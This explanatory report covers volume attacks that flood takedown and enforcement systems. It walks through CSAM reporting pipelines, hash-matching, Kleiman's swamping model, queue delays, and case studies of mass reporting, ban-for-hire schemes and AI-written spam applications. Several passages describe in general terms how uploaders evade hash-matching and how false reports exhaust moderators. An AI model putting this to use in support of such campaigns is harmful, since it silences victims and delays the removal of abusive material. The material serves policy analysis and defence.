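# Volume attacks on takedown and enforcement systems in the age of generative AI

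## What is a volume attack on an enforcement system?

In a volume attack, someone deliberately sends an enforcement system more items, reports or complaints than it can process, so that decisions are late, wrong or never made. The attacker exploits a limit of case-by-case enforcement, which is how websites, police forces and courts mostly enforce rules against prohibited content. Somebody reports an image, a post or a video, somebody judges it, and the host removes it or a prosecutor charges the person who made it. Each item, notice or offender needs a separate decision, and the number of people who can make those decisions grows slowly if at all. When nobody intends the strain, it is called incidental overload.

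The prohibited material ranges from spam and pirated films to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which may be real or AI-generated, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). With generative AI, meaning programs that write text and make pictures on request, producing another item or complaint takes almost no effort, but deciding what to do about that item still takes a person about as much work as before.

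### One image, from upload to prosecution

US law does not oblige platforms to scan for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that users upload, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 18, §2258A*. Many large platforms scan anyway. Google's software compares a fingerprint of each file with fingerprints of known CSAM, and a separate AI classifier flags likely new material. Users and charities report further images, according to Google's *What is CSAM?*. Each of these reports is a person's accusation, which somebody still has to judge.

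The next step is review. Google's staff look at all newly identified CSAM before the company acts on it, but some platforms let software alone decide on matches with known files. Removing the content is mechanical, though the company must also decide whether to warn the user, restrict the account or close it. Users who lose an account can appeal, and Google considers such appeals up to twice. In the European Union, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars platforms from leaving appeals to software alone and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions.

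Separately, US law requires the platform to report the image "as soon as reasonably possible" after it has actual knowledge of the material (govinfo, *Reporting requirements of providers*, 2022). A platform with 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report risks a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The report goes to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives millions of reports a year. Software at the platform often compiles and sends the report without anyone opening the file. NCMEC then tries to locate the users involved and forwards the report to police in the United States or abroad, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. In Europe, Article 18 of the same Act (also in Prighter) requires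 a host to promptly tell the authorities of any suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

People do nearly all the work from this point on. Most reports that stay in the United States go to one of several dozen police task forces on internet crimes against children, where a detective decides whether to close the report, investigate it or pass it to local police. The detective hopes for an actionable report, one with enough information about a suspect, victim or place to investigate. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and civil society groups to describe how difficult the choice is. Two reports may each show one user posting one decades-old image, and the detective cannot tell from the paperwork which one leads to an adult who is abusing a child now and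 which leads nowhere. If an investigation produces a suspect, a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges, and a judge or jury decides on guilt.

Capacity therefore shrinks as a case moves along the chain, from software that can check every upload to a detective with eight new reports. Shortcuts by platforms also create work for police. A US appeals court held in 2021 that police need a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the platform had viewed it, while other courts accept a fingerprint match as enough. If a platform spares its moderators from viewing a known image, a detective may therefore have to apply for a warrant. In Grossman and colleagues' scenario, the detective gets the warrant and finds a meme that the office sees hundreds of times a year. Delays also hinder investigations. The Stanford Internet Observatory found that when platforms had to keep reported material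 for only 90 days, it had often gone by the time police asked for it. Congress has since extended the period to a year.

### Notice-and-takedown and hash-matching

Copyright enforcement usually relies not on police but on notice-and-takedown, a legal scheme in which a host removes content after a complaint to avoid liability or a penalty. Under the American version, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a rightsholder sends a signed notice identifying the work and the infringing copy and stating a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The law doesn't compel the host to comply, but a host that removes the copy "expeditiously" and tells the uploader is shielded from paying damages for its users' infringements. It therefore has a strong reason to remove material and little reason to investigate. An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a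 counter-notice under penalty of perjury, giving a name and address and consenting to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host then restores the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the complainant has sued. Anyone who knowingly lies in a notice is liable for damages, but Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns* points out that courts consider what the sender actually believed, so honest mistakes go unpunished and people who leave the job to an AI system may also escape liability. The Take It Down Act, a US law of 2025, applies the complaint-and-removal half of the scheme to NCII, with a 48-hour deadline.

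Hash-matching starts from the file instead of a complaint. Software computes a short fingerprint of an upload, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known prohibited files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when the picture changes little, so it can also find altered copies. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes a simplified perceptual hash in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). Software turns the picture grey, shrinks it, cuts it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 or 0 for each square according to whether the square is brighter or darker than the average. That gives a string of 25 digits. The distance d between two such strings can be as simple as the number of positions where they differ, and two pictures match if d ≤ ε, where ε is a threshold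 that the operator picks. Raising ε catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. In *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large image dataset, a common 64-bit hash put a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug one digit apart, because each was a small object on a plain background. No threshold helps with a picture that nobody has listed, so hash systems cannot detect new material, as *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on software for analysing child-exploitation cases, observes.

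### What an attacker can flood

An imaginary photo-sharing site has four moderators, each of whom can judge 200 items a day. Together they can decide 800 cases a day, and 600 arrive on an ordinary day. A man wants to keep stolen intimate pictures of his former partner online. He could upload thousands of variants, so that some stay up while the moderators remove others. He could file 5,000 false reports against strangers' holiday photographs in one afternoon, so that her genuine report waits behind more than six days' work. Or he could appeal against every removal, so that the moderators must judge each picture twice. Because 600 ordinary cases still arrive each day, the site can reduce its backlog by only 200 cases a day and would need 25 days to clear the false reports.

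Outside the example, the most visible volume attacks are floods of content. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, copies reached YouTube at up to one per second, and Facebook removed 1.5 million videos of the attack in 24 hours. Just Security's *Scramble to Erase New Zealand Attack Videos Exposes Pitfalls Too* describes how uploaders defeated hash-matching by changing the speed, colour or compression, and how YouTube suspended human review of flagged items to remove them faster. Such a flood can also protect the people who post, because each offender's risk of punishment falls when offences rise and enforcement capacity does not, an effect known as enforcement swamping.

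People can flood a complaint system with reports or notices to attack its operators or other users. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020), a study of Wikipedia, notes that disgruntled users can coordinate their reports to overwhelm moderators and target opposing views. It also notes that communities adopted automatic flagging partly because it seemed harder to manipulate.

Floods of appeals or court cases burden the stages where human judgement is hardest to replace. The European rule on appeals protects users from automated errors, but it also prevents platforms from handling a flood of appeals with software alone. Courts have long dealt with "vexatious litigants", who file many meritless claims. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, point out that such a litigant has a right to file each claim even though the claims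 together overwhelm the court. Until now, filing so many claims has taken enough effort that these litigants were few and courts could deal with them individually.

### Deliberate attack or incidental overload

A long queue can form without an attack, and it looks the same either way. The CyberTipline's difficulties, for instance, come largely from platforms that send automated, incomplete or unreviewed reports to comply with the law. Complaints to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which enforces privacy law, have surged as people use AI to write them, and the commissioners have asked complainants to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

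Most surges in requests appear to come from people acting in good faith, so malice is a poor default explanation for them. Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries for government services under strain from AI-assisted requests. In 11 of those countries, they found a total of 84 cases where officials or reputable outsiders blamed AI for a surge. Most involved ordinary users acting honestly. Some involved individuals cheating for gain, such as applicants for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and a few were organised campaigns, including mass challenges to voter registrations. The sample contains only surges that someone publicly attributed to AI, and it cannot show that AI caused them. It also covers requests to governments, not reports to platforms.

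Evidence of intent has to come from something other than the number of complaints. Good evidence includes recruitment, duplicate accounts, a narrow set of targets, and accusations that the senders must know to be false. A Reuters story in BusinessWorld describes recruitment by a Vietnamese Facebook group called "E47", which mobilised its members to report posts they disliked. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a second Vietnamese network with all of these features. Its members used real and duplicate accounts to file hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against activists and critics of the government. Private messages that state the aim would be stronger evidence, but outsiders seldom see them.

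Coordination alone doesn't show what the senders wanted. Meta's *Security* page defines mass reporting as coordinated abuse of reporting systems to get accounts or content "incorrectly taken down". Someone with that goal wants a wrong decision about one person, and may not care whether the moderators fall behind. A few thousand complaints would hardly overwhelm a company of Facebook's size. The Vietnamese campaign counts as a volume attack to the extent that its members relied on numbers to produce the error. The distinction matters in practice because a platform can remove a hostile network, whereas a fee or a limit on submissions also turns away honest complainants and, as Schmitz and colleagues warn, may not deter an adversary.

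### What generative AI changes

First, each item takes less effort to file. People tend to file a request when they expect the gain to outweigh the effort, so easier filing brings out complaints that nobody bothered to make before. This happened without AI when Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services and reports rose by 33%. Chatbots reduce the effort further. According to a Guardian investigation described in Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), people in Britain can now produce a complaint in seconds that takes staff far longer to read and answer. A Labour Party caseworker said that AI had a part in half of the emails the party receives. The complaints also get longer. Of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, 60% involved more requests and 90% involved more complex ones, with some letters to German social courts running past 4,000 pages. A cap on the number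 of submissions doesn't limit their length. Governments brought in AI tools in response in a quarter of the cases, but most of those tools handle a single step and leave the decision to an official.

Novelty matters most for images. Older floods consisted largely of copies, and one entry in a hash list can stop a million copies. An image generator can make every picture new, so that none matches the list. At a company with Google's procedure, a classifier may still flag the picture, but a member of staff must then look at it. This moves work from hash matching, the stage of enforcement that takes the least effort, to human review, one of the stages that take the most. Adding the new picture to the list afterwards stops only re-uploads of that picture.

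A well-argued complaint with correct legal references used to take effort or a lawyer, so its plausibility helped readers judge whether it had merit. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who bring US federal civil cases without a lawyer, suggests that this signal is weakening. It estimates that 13.9% of complaints written without a standard form since AI tools became public show signs of AI drafting. Those complaints cite far more law than the others, but courts dismiss them more often and they win no more often. First-time filers are over-represented among them, so inexperience may explain some of the dismissals. The method also misses people who used AI only for research or light editing. A clerk who once set aside incoherent letters at a glance now has to read further into each one to find out whether it contains a case.

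## Why can a flood of violations protect each violator?

Enforcement swamping reinforces itself. When offences outgrow enforcement, each offender's risk of punishment falls, which tempts more people to offend and lowers the risk further. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, described this loop in a 1993 paper. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a 2005 report to the US Department of Justice, he compared offenders to prey animals, which find safety in numbers.

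Let D be the probability that the authorities detect a violation, and S the penalty for a detected violation, in money. The expected punishment per violation is D × S. Someone with no scruples about the rule will break it whenever D × S is less than X, the cost of obeying. Suppose the authorities can punish at most C violations a day and people commit N, where N is larger than C. Then D = C/N, so the expected punishment is C × S/N, which shrinks as N grows.

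### Kleiman's car park

In Kleiman's main example, 1,000 commuters choose each morning between paying $10 to park legally and risking a $30 fine by parking in a shoppers' car park. The city's only ticket-writer can write at most 100 tickets a day. The commuters want to park as cheaply as possible.

If all 1,000 drivers park illegally, each has a one-in-ten chance of a $30 ticket, for an expected fine of $3. Parking legally costs $10, so they keep parking illegally, even though the city imposes $3,000 in fines every day. If all 1,000 park legally, anyone who cheats alone is certain to get a ticket and would pay $30 to save $10, so nobody cheats. Game theorists call each situation a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing course alone. Kleiman associates the lawless one with Boston and the lawful one with Minneapolis.

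The tipping point between the two outcomes is 300 illegal parkers. With N illegal parkers, where N is at least 100, the expected fine is 100/N × $30, or $3,000/N, which equals the $10 price of legal parking when N is 300. At 250 illegal parkers the expected fine is $12, so some of them start paying for legal parking, the risk for the rest goes up, and eventually nobody cheats. At 400 it is only $7.50, so more commuters join in until all 1,000 are cheating. Which outcome occurs depends on how many people were cheating at the start, even with the same commuters, fine and ticket-writer.

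| Illegal parkers | Expected fine, one ticket-writer | Expected fine, four ticket-writers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $30 | $30 |
| 250 | $12 | $30 |
| 300 | $10 | $30 |
| 400 | $7.50 | $30 |
| 800 | $3.75 | $15 |
| 1,000 | $3 | $12 |

Four ticket-writers would end the lawless equilibrium, because the expected fine is then $12 even when everybody cheats. With three it would be $9, which is not enough. Once 200 commuters stop cheating, the other 800 have an even chance of a ticket, and compliance spreads from there. Daily fines jump from $3,000 to $12,000 at first, then fall towards zero. The city can then send three of the ticket-writers elsewhere, since one can handle the few remaining offenders. Without extra staff, the city would have to raise the fine to about $100 to get the same result.

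A temporary increase in enforcement can thus have a lasting effect. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) recounts that he and Beau Kilmer later proved this under fairly weak assumptions about behaviour. Enforcing early also takes fewer people, since one ticket-writer can restore order among 250 cheats, but 1,000 cheats require four. Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman's *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (2016) likewise found, using models of cigarette smuggling, that enforcement achieves more before an illegal market has grown. A firm under contract to the tobacco company Altria paid for that study.

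Kleiman noticed a weakness in the lawful equilibrium. Once the extra ticket-writers have left, all 1,000 commuters could agree to park illegally on the same day and swamp the system again. By his numbers, 301 would be enough to push the expected fine below $10. He did not worry much about this because the commuters would have to coordinate, and offenders who crowd into the same place rarely do. But a volume attack is planned, and one person with generative AI and a few hundred accounts can now commit violations that used to take a few hundred people.

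### How false reports use up capacity

An attacker can also reduce C without changing N. If pranksters call Kleiman's ticket-writer to 50 legally parked cars a day, and each visit takes as long as writing a ticket, only 50 tickets a day remain for real offenders. The tipping point then falls from 300 illegal parkers to 150. With 200 people parking illegally, the expected fine for each drops from $15 to $7.50, so they no longer have reason to stop and other commuters have reason to join them.

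False reports also delay decisions about genuine ones, and the delay grows much faster than the number of reports. Take one moderator who can decide 100 cases a day on average, with reports arriving at random times. In the simplest model of such a queue, which also assumes that cases vary randomly in length, the mean time from a report's arrival to the decision is

T = 1/(capacity − arrivals).

T is 0.02 days at 50 reports a day, 0.1 days at 90, and a full day at 99. Going from 90 to 99 reports, a 10% increase, makes everyone wait ten times as long. This happens because reports arrive at random, sometimes in bunches, and a moderator with almost no spare time takes very long to clear a bunch.

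At 100 or more reports a day, the formula no longer applies because the queue never reaches a stable length. With 120 reports a day, the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 7,300 after a year. If the moderator takes cases in order, a victim who files a report at that point waits 73 days for a decision.

An attacker therefore needs to fill only the spare capacity. If the moderator already receives 90 genuine reports a day, nine false ones lengthen a short wait to a day, and 30 create a backlog that keeps growing. The moderator could keep the queue short by picking 100 of the 120 reports at random and discarding the rest, but then 15 of the 90 victims who report each day would get no decision. Sorting the reports first helps only if the moderator can recognise a false report much faster than it can judge one.

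### What each side pays

Hiring more moderators is a poor answer if each case costs far more to judge than to create. As an invented example, suppose a moderator costs $160 a day and judges 100 cases, while a false report costs the attacker one cent. The attacker can then fill the moderator's day for $1, and the platform has to spend $160 to keep up.

The ratio can also work against the attacker. If the false reports are copies, the moderator can judge one and dismiss the other 499, which lowers the moderator's cost to a third of a cent per report, less than the attacker paid. Generative AI weakens this defence because the attacker can use it to word every report differently. The attacker also has expenses beyond the text, such as accounts that the platform has not yet blocked, and a fee or a limit on submissions would add to them.

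Costs vary just as widely within an enforcement agency. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) lists them for a tax office in Jesús María, a district of Lima, Peru. An email to a late taxpayer costs 0.18 soles, and the office can send 16,000 a month. An order to seize money from a taxpayer's bank account, called a garnishment, costs 60.80 soles, and the office can issue about 400 a month. Taxpayers who ignore the emails have only garnishment to fear, so for them C is about 400. A platform that can receive a million reports a day but judge only a few thousand is in the same position.

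### Evidence from crime and the courts

Colombia's wave of violence in the 1980s looks like swamping on a national scale. *Increasing Returns and the Evolution of Violent Crime* (Gaviria, 1998) reports that homicides almost tripled while homicide indictments stayed at around 5,000 a year, so a killer's chance of being charged fell by nearly two-thirds. Gaviria argues that the struggle over the cocaine trade overwhelmed a weak justice system, and that other criminals noticed. Kidnappings, car thefts and bank robberies rose after homicides did, which fits this sequence. Most of the killings had no direct connection to the traffickers.

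Gaviria also tested for multiple equilibria. If places tip towards either low or high crime, their crime rates should bunch around a few values instead of spreading evenly. Across 25 Colombian states in 1992, sorting the homicide rates into two clusters accounted for 68% of the variance, and three clusters accounted for 88%. The clusters had formed during the escalation.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Adding clusters nearly always reduces the variance, and the most violent cluster contained a single state, Antioquia. The fall in indictments per homicide shows that the system failed to keep up, but not that anyone killed because of it. Gaviria describes two other mechanisms that could produce a similar pattern. Local criminals may have learned techniques and bought weapons from the traffickers, and young men may have come to see violence as normal. Gaviria thinks all three played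 a part.

Shortages of judges offer a cleaner test of one link in the theory, that lower capacity means less punishment. *Resource Constraints and the Criminal Justice System* (Yang, 2016) isolates the effect of vacant judgeships in US federal courts by using vacancies that arise when judges die or become eligible for a pension, since the timing of these events has little to do with local crime. Prosecutors dismissed more cases during vacancies, and the defendants they did prosecute were less likely to go to prison. With a tenth of judgeships vacant, the courts sent about 1,000 fewer people to prison each year than they would have with a full bench. This supports the link between capacity and punishment, but it does not show whether potential offenders noticed and committed more crimes.

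A court can also run short of capacity because each case takes more work. In 2020 New York began to require prosecutors to find evidence and share it with the defence much earlier. *Resource Attacks on the Criminal Legal System* (Lowens, 2025) reports that prosecutors often missed the deadlines, and that the share of misdemeanour cases dismissed in New York City rose from 32.6% to 55.2%. Long AI-written complaints could similarly increase the work an agency has to do on each case.

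Lowens, a public defender who wants a smaller criminal justice system, calls such measures "resource attacks". The term also covers plea strikes, in which defendants agree to reject plea bargains and demand trials to overwhelm the courts. A plea strike is a volume attack made up entirely of lawful requests. Lowens warns that the effects of resource attacks often fade. New York State allocated more than $300 million over three years to help police and prosecutors with the new work, and dismissals appear to have declined from their peak. Kleiman's C is fixed day to day, but a government that cares enough about an offence can raise C within a few years.

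### Concentrating enforcement on a few offenders

Kleiman also proposed a remedy for a city that cannot hire more ticket-writers. The ticket-writer starts at the front of the car park every day, and a sign says so. Anyone in the first 100 spaces is certain to get a ticket, so parking there is a mistake even if 900 other people are cheating. When 20 of those spaces fall empty, the ticket-writer reaches space 120. As more drivers leave, the area where a ticket is certain grows until it covers the whole car park.

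Any order of priority would work, even lowest number plate first, as long as drivers can tell when their turn has come. The city should announce only what it can enforce. If it declared the whole car park a zero-tolerance zone with one ticket-writer on duty, most drivers would soon see that it was bluffing and discount its next warning.

*Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2022), the study of the Lima tax office, proves that when an authority picks offenders to punish at random, both high and low compliance can be stable. If it announces a ranking and follows it, only high compliance can last among fully rational people. The first person on the list complies because they would otherwise be certain to be punished. The second foresees this and complies too, and so on down the list, so in theory the capacity to punish one person is enough to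 make any number comply.

The chain gets shorter if some people cannot comply. Suppose the authority can punish 10% of the population, and 20% are unable to pay. If those people are spread evenly through the list, punishing the ones in the first half uses up all the authority's capacity, so the threat doesn't reach the second half.

Chassang and colleagues then tried the scheme on online volunteers in groups of ten. Each player owed 100 points and could settle early for about 90, and the enforcer could collect from only one of those who refused. Under random enforcement, 44% settled. Telling players their rank raised that rate by seven percentage points, which could be chance. Telling them their rank and updating it as others settled raised the rate by 32 percentage points. The ranking alone did little because few people reason through a long chain of other people's decisions, but players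 responded when they could see that they were next.

The field trial in Lima covered 13,432 late taxpayers in 2021. The tax office handled half of them as usual, warning everyone at once and later garnishing some accounts. It ranked the other half by how much it expected to collect for each garnishment it might need. The top 400 received a firm deadline averaging six weeks, and as people paid, others took their places. The new system used 533 garnishments and the old one 531, but the new one brought in 9.2% more tax, or 7.5% after a correction for a few large payments. It also needed about a third as many letters and other preliminary steps.

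That is a useful gain, but not a shift between equilibria. Most residents of Jesús María already paid, and the district had refused tax amnesties for two years, which made its threats believable. Kapon and colleagues also found that taxpayers at the bottom of the ranking, who could tell from the announcement that they would not come first, became slightly less likely to pay.

Organised offenders can defeat concentrated enforcement. Chassang and colleagues point out that a group could ask the members ranked highest on the enforcer's list to refuse to comply, and compensate them for the punishment. The enforcer would then use all its capacity on them, and everyone ranked below them would be safe. This was unlikely in Lima because the taxpayers were numerous and did not know one another. A single attacker can do the same by placing disposable accounts at the top of the platform's list.

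### How far the model applies to online content

None of these tests involved online content, where enforcement differs significantly from parking control. The model fits best where people do the enforcement work and the penalty is serious, as in police investigations of CSAM.

Gaviria notes that the argument for swamping may fail if a fixed number of criminals each commit more crimes. Suppose reviewers examine 1% of uploads at random, and one person uploads 500 illegal images. The chance that they examine at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. If a single discovery leads to arrest, the flood makes the uploader's arrest almost certain. It helps only someone whose uploads investigators cannot connect, for instance because each comes from a new account with false details.

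A hash-matching system can compare every upload with its list, so a known image is no safer among a million uploads than among a thousand. In this case C grows with N, provided the operator adds computers. The limit applies again when a person has to check the flagged files, and the number of innocent files among them grows with the number of uploads.

The biggest difference is that removal is hardly a punishment. A commuter with a ticket is worse off than one who paid to park, but a spammer whose post is removed has lost only the effort of posting it. S is close to zero, so D × S stays close to zero however many posts the moderators find. Suppose a post costs one cent to make and earns $2 for every day it stays online. If moderators delete it after an hour, it has still earned about eight cents. Faster removal reduces the harm to victims, but it would not persuade this spammer to obey the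 rules. The spammer still gains from flooding the moderators, because each post then stays up longer. An account ban counts as a penalty only if the account takes money or effort to replace.

Finally, Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, describes rule-following as a response to how likely people think they are to be caught and punished, which may be far from the real likelihood. In the Lima trial, legal writs, the formal warnings that precede garnishment, made taxpayers much more likely to pay, although the office could send nearly 6,000 writs a month and garnish only 400 accounts. Kapon and colleagues concluded that the taxpayers may not have been weighing the true odds. An overloaded system may therefore go on deterring people who do not know it is overloaded. Someone who floods a platform on purpose is less likely to misjudge the risk, because they can upload 100 images and count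 how many are still there a week later.

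## Who floods enforcement systems on purpose, and why?

Most people who deliberately flood an enforcement system want it to do something for them, such as punish a rival, silence a critic or let their advertising through. Wasting the enforcers' time for its own sake seems to be rarer. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022), a paper on reporting hotlines, calls this "report spam", which includes silent calls and recorded music. Governments have a further reason, since a flood can bury posts they have no power to delete. Very few of the known cases have been proven to involve generative AI.

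### Getting a rival punished

Discord is a chat service where users run their own group spaces, called servers. According to 404 Media's *Criminals Are Weaponizing Child Abuse Imagery to Ban Discord Servers*, members of servers devoted to hacking and fraud uploaded child sexual abuse material to their competitors' servers so that Discord would shut those servers down. This is a marginal case of a volume attack, because the attackers relied on the seriousness of the material, and a single image may be enough to get a server shut down. The more severely a platform punishes an offence, the more a criminal gains by planting evidence of it on somebody else. There is no evidence that AI generated the images.

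The motive is much less clear in an August 2023 attack on Lemmy, software for running discussion forums. Lemmy servers belong to the fediverse, a network of independently run social sites that exchange posts. Fediverse Report's *Last Week in Fediverse* describes how new accounts on lemmy.world, the largest Lemmy server, posted CSAM in several communities. The administrators ended open sign-up on a Monday. The next day, the attackers posted from accounts on other servers, where lemmy.world's administrators could not control sign-ups. The administrators then closed the community that seemed to be the main target.

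By then the images had spread to other servers, because when a member of one Lemmy server follows a community on another, the member's server stores copies of that community's pictures. Many administrators now had CSAM on their own machines. They could not accept the text of a post without its pictures, and deleting selected pictures was difficult, so some erased every picture that had come from another server. One wrote a tool that found likely CSAM and deleted it, although administrators subject to American law must report and preserve what they find. Several volunteers decided that running a server was no longer worth the risk.

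The attackers clearly acted on purpose, since they moved to other servers as soon as lemmy.world blocked them. Fediverse Report suggested that they wanted people to see the material, but did not identify them. They may have wanted the community closed, or just enjoyed shocking people. There is no evidence that they used generative AI.

A feud between Japanese teenagers left better evidence of motive. In February 2024, newly created accounts spread spam across servers running Mastodon and Misskey, two fediverse programs similar to Twitter. The messages blamed a member of KuronekoServer, a student group that makes software for Discord. Fyra Labs' *Cyberbullying Gone Global* traces the first wave to a rival group of mainly middle-school pupils. The investigators found an earlier quarrel between the two groups, test messages that praised the rivals, and a scheme that rewarded members for each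 raid. They concluded that the spammers wanted KuronekoServer to look like a criminal organisation, but called this speculative and could not link every later wave to the same people. Emelia Smith, an engineer who works on fediverse safety, told TechCrunch she thought the teenagers just wanted to show they could do it.

A simple script created the accounts and sent the messages, so the attackers didn't need AI. Mastodon's developers responded by making closed registration the default, according to Sunny Garden (2024), a Mastodon server's newsletter. That October, somebody apparently used the same script in another quarrel between young people in Japan (IFTAS, *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack*, 2024).

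### Drowning out speech

In *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2014) distinguished three forms of online censorship. A government can frighten people out of speaking, make information slower or harder to reach, or flood the internet with other material to bury it. Her later book argues that censorship can work very well even when it is easy to get around, according to the publisher's summary in ChinaFile's *Censored*. Flooding fits this argument because the unwelcome post stays online, but a reader who must scroll past 500 advertisements to find it will probably give up.

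Flooding targets readers, so it does not have to involve an enforcement system. On a foreign platform, however, moderators have to find and remove the spam, and the censorship lasts until they catch up.

The best-known suspected case may not have been deliberate. In November 2022 a fire killed several residents of an apartment building in Urumqi, where the authorities had locked people in under China's COVID rules, and protests broke out in many cities. People who searched Twitter for those cities' Chinese names found masses of ads for escorts and gambling. Michigan Public (2022) reported that some observers accused the Chinese government of trying to hide the protests. Alex Stamos, then director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, at first thought the spam looked intentional. *Twitter’s Chinese “sex bots” may just be sex bots* (Matsakis, 2022) reported that by the end of that week he thought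 Twitter's defences against spam in languages other than English might be collapsing.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, an analysis by David Thiel, supports the second explanation. A search that began on 29 November showed a sharp rise in tweets naming Chinese cities on the 27th and 28th, most of it spam. But a longer search showed that similar spam had been common before the fire. When Thiel repeated the search for the original dates on 8 December, the peak of 70,000 tweets on the 28th had shrunk by almost half, because Twitter had since removed much of the spam. A search on 4 December, when the protests had largely ended, found an even larger surge in the previous two days. Spam always seems to have surged just before a search because moderators have not yet deleted the newest tweets.

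Thiel also argued that a censor would have flooded the protesters' own hashtags rather than city names. He found no evidence that anyone designed the spam to hide the protests or that the government was behind it. A state role remains possible, but ordinary advertising and Twitter's recent staff cuts are enough to explain what people saw. The spam buried real news, but this looks more like a side effect than a deliberate volume attack. It began before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and nothing suggests that generative AI wrote it.

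Better evidence of deliberate flooding by Chinese officials emerged in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who used the chatbot to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The tactics in the reports included mass posting and abusive complaints about dissidents' accounts. The work seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff, who used thousands of fake accounts. Operators also forged American court documents to try to get social media content taken down but never fully carried out the plan, according to Taiwan News.

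An operator's own documents are unusually good evidence of intent, although officials may exaggerate to impress their superiors. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the tactics described in them. The user clearly relied on ChatGPT for editing, and the documents indicate that the operators ran Chinese AI models on their own systems, but this doesn't establish that AI wrote the complaints.

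### Silencing a target through the rules

False complaints can succeed because some platforms treat the number of complaints as a sign of guilt. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023), a study of reporting on encrypted services, notes that some platforms hide a post after many reports until a moderator can review it. Moderators may also give in if enough people complain. When a platform hides posts before review, a slow queue helps the attacker by keeping the post hidden longer.

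Governments and their supporters have used mass reporting in several countries. Besides the Vietnamese network that Meta removed in 2021, JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes one in Bolivia, linked to the government and the ruling party, that combined fake accounts with mass reports against opposition figures. Governments may dispute who the attackers were, as Vietnam's government did when it said the accounts Meta had removed belonged to "anti-state" elements, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*.

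Some people flood enforcement systems for money. In 2021 Motherboard found advertisements for Instagram bans, as well as free scripts that reported the same account repeatedly. A ban cost as little as $5, while restoring an account could cost thousands of dollars. Some ban sellers also had ties to a restoration service (PetaPixel's *Scammers Accept Cash to Get Anyone Banned from Instagram* (2021)).

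ProPublica investigated a seller who called himself OBN and wrote that he had made "about $300k just off banning and unbanning pages". More than half a dozen people, with over 45 million followers between them, lost their accounts shortly after he threatened to report them. One of his targets sued Meta and submitted screenshots in which OBN said someone had paid him $3,000 to ban her. She paid him the same amount to reverse the ban, but he did not get her account back.

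OBN's boasts are evidence of intent, but they also advertised his services. Meta told ProPublica that he had some short-term success but mostly took money by falsely claiming he could ban and restore accounts. He also used impersonation and hacking, so filing many complaints was only part of his method.

Another seller, Idriss Qibaa, said on a podcast in 2024 that more than 200 people paid him every month to keep their accounts. He put his income at over $600,000 a month. Meta later sued him, alleging that Instagram had disabled accounts the same day he submitted false reports about them (Court Watch's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage*). If so, Instagram's system was easy to fool but not overloaded, since an overloaded system would have taken longer.

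In a new form of the trade, extortionists file false copyright complaints to trigger Instagram's automatic penalties for repeated violations, according to The News International's *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (2026). One victim with more than 1.5 million followers paid $50 to recover his account. The scammers offer to withdraw their complaints for a fee, according to Bradbury's *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (2026). AI can write copyright notices, but a scheme that needs only a few complaints per victim gains little from it. There is no clear evidence that any of these banning schemes use generative AI.

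### Getting past the gatekeepers

The best evidence of AI use comes from spammers who want to join small communities. Many Mastodon servers ask applicants to explain in a sentence or two why they want to join, and a volunteer reads the answers. In *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*, Kingsbury described in mid-2025 how this defence failed on a server for about 600 queer people interested in leather. For almost six years, the question had kept out all but a handful of spammers. Then Kingsbury approved a fluent application that mentioned suitable interests and the importance of consent. A few hours later, the new member advertised a market report on graphene batteries.

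Accounts with the same name had applied to join other servers, each time with an answer that suited the community. One of those servers had seven users. Kingsbury strongly suspected a language model but could not prove it, and the case rests largely on cost. Paying someone $6 an hour to spend ten minutes studying a site and writing an application would cost the spammer a dollar, which an audience of seven is unlikely to repay. A language model can write the application for a fraction of a cent.

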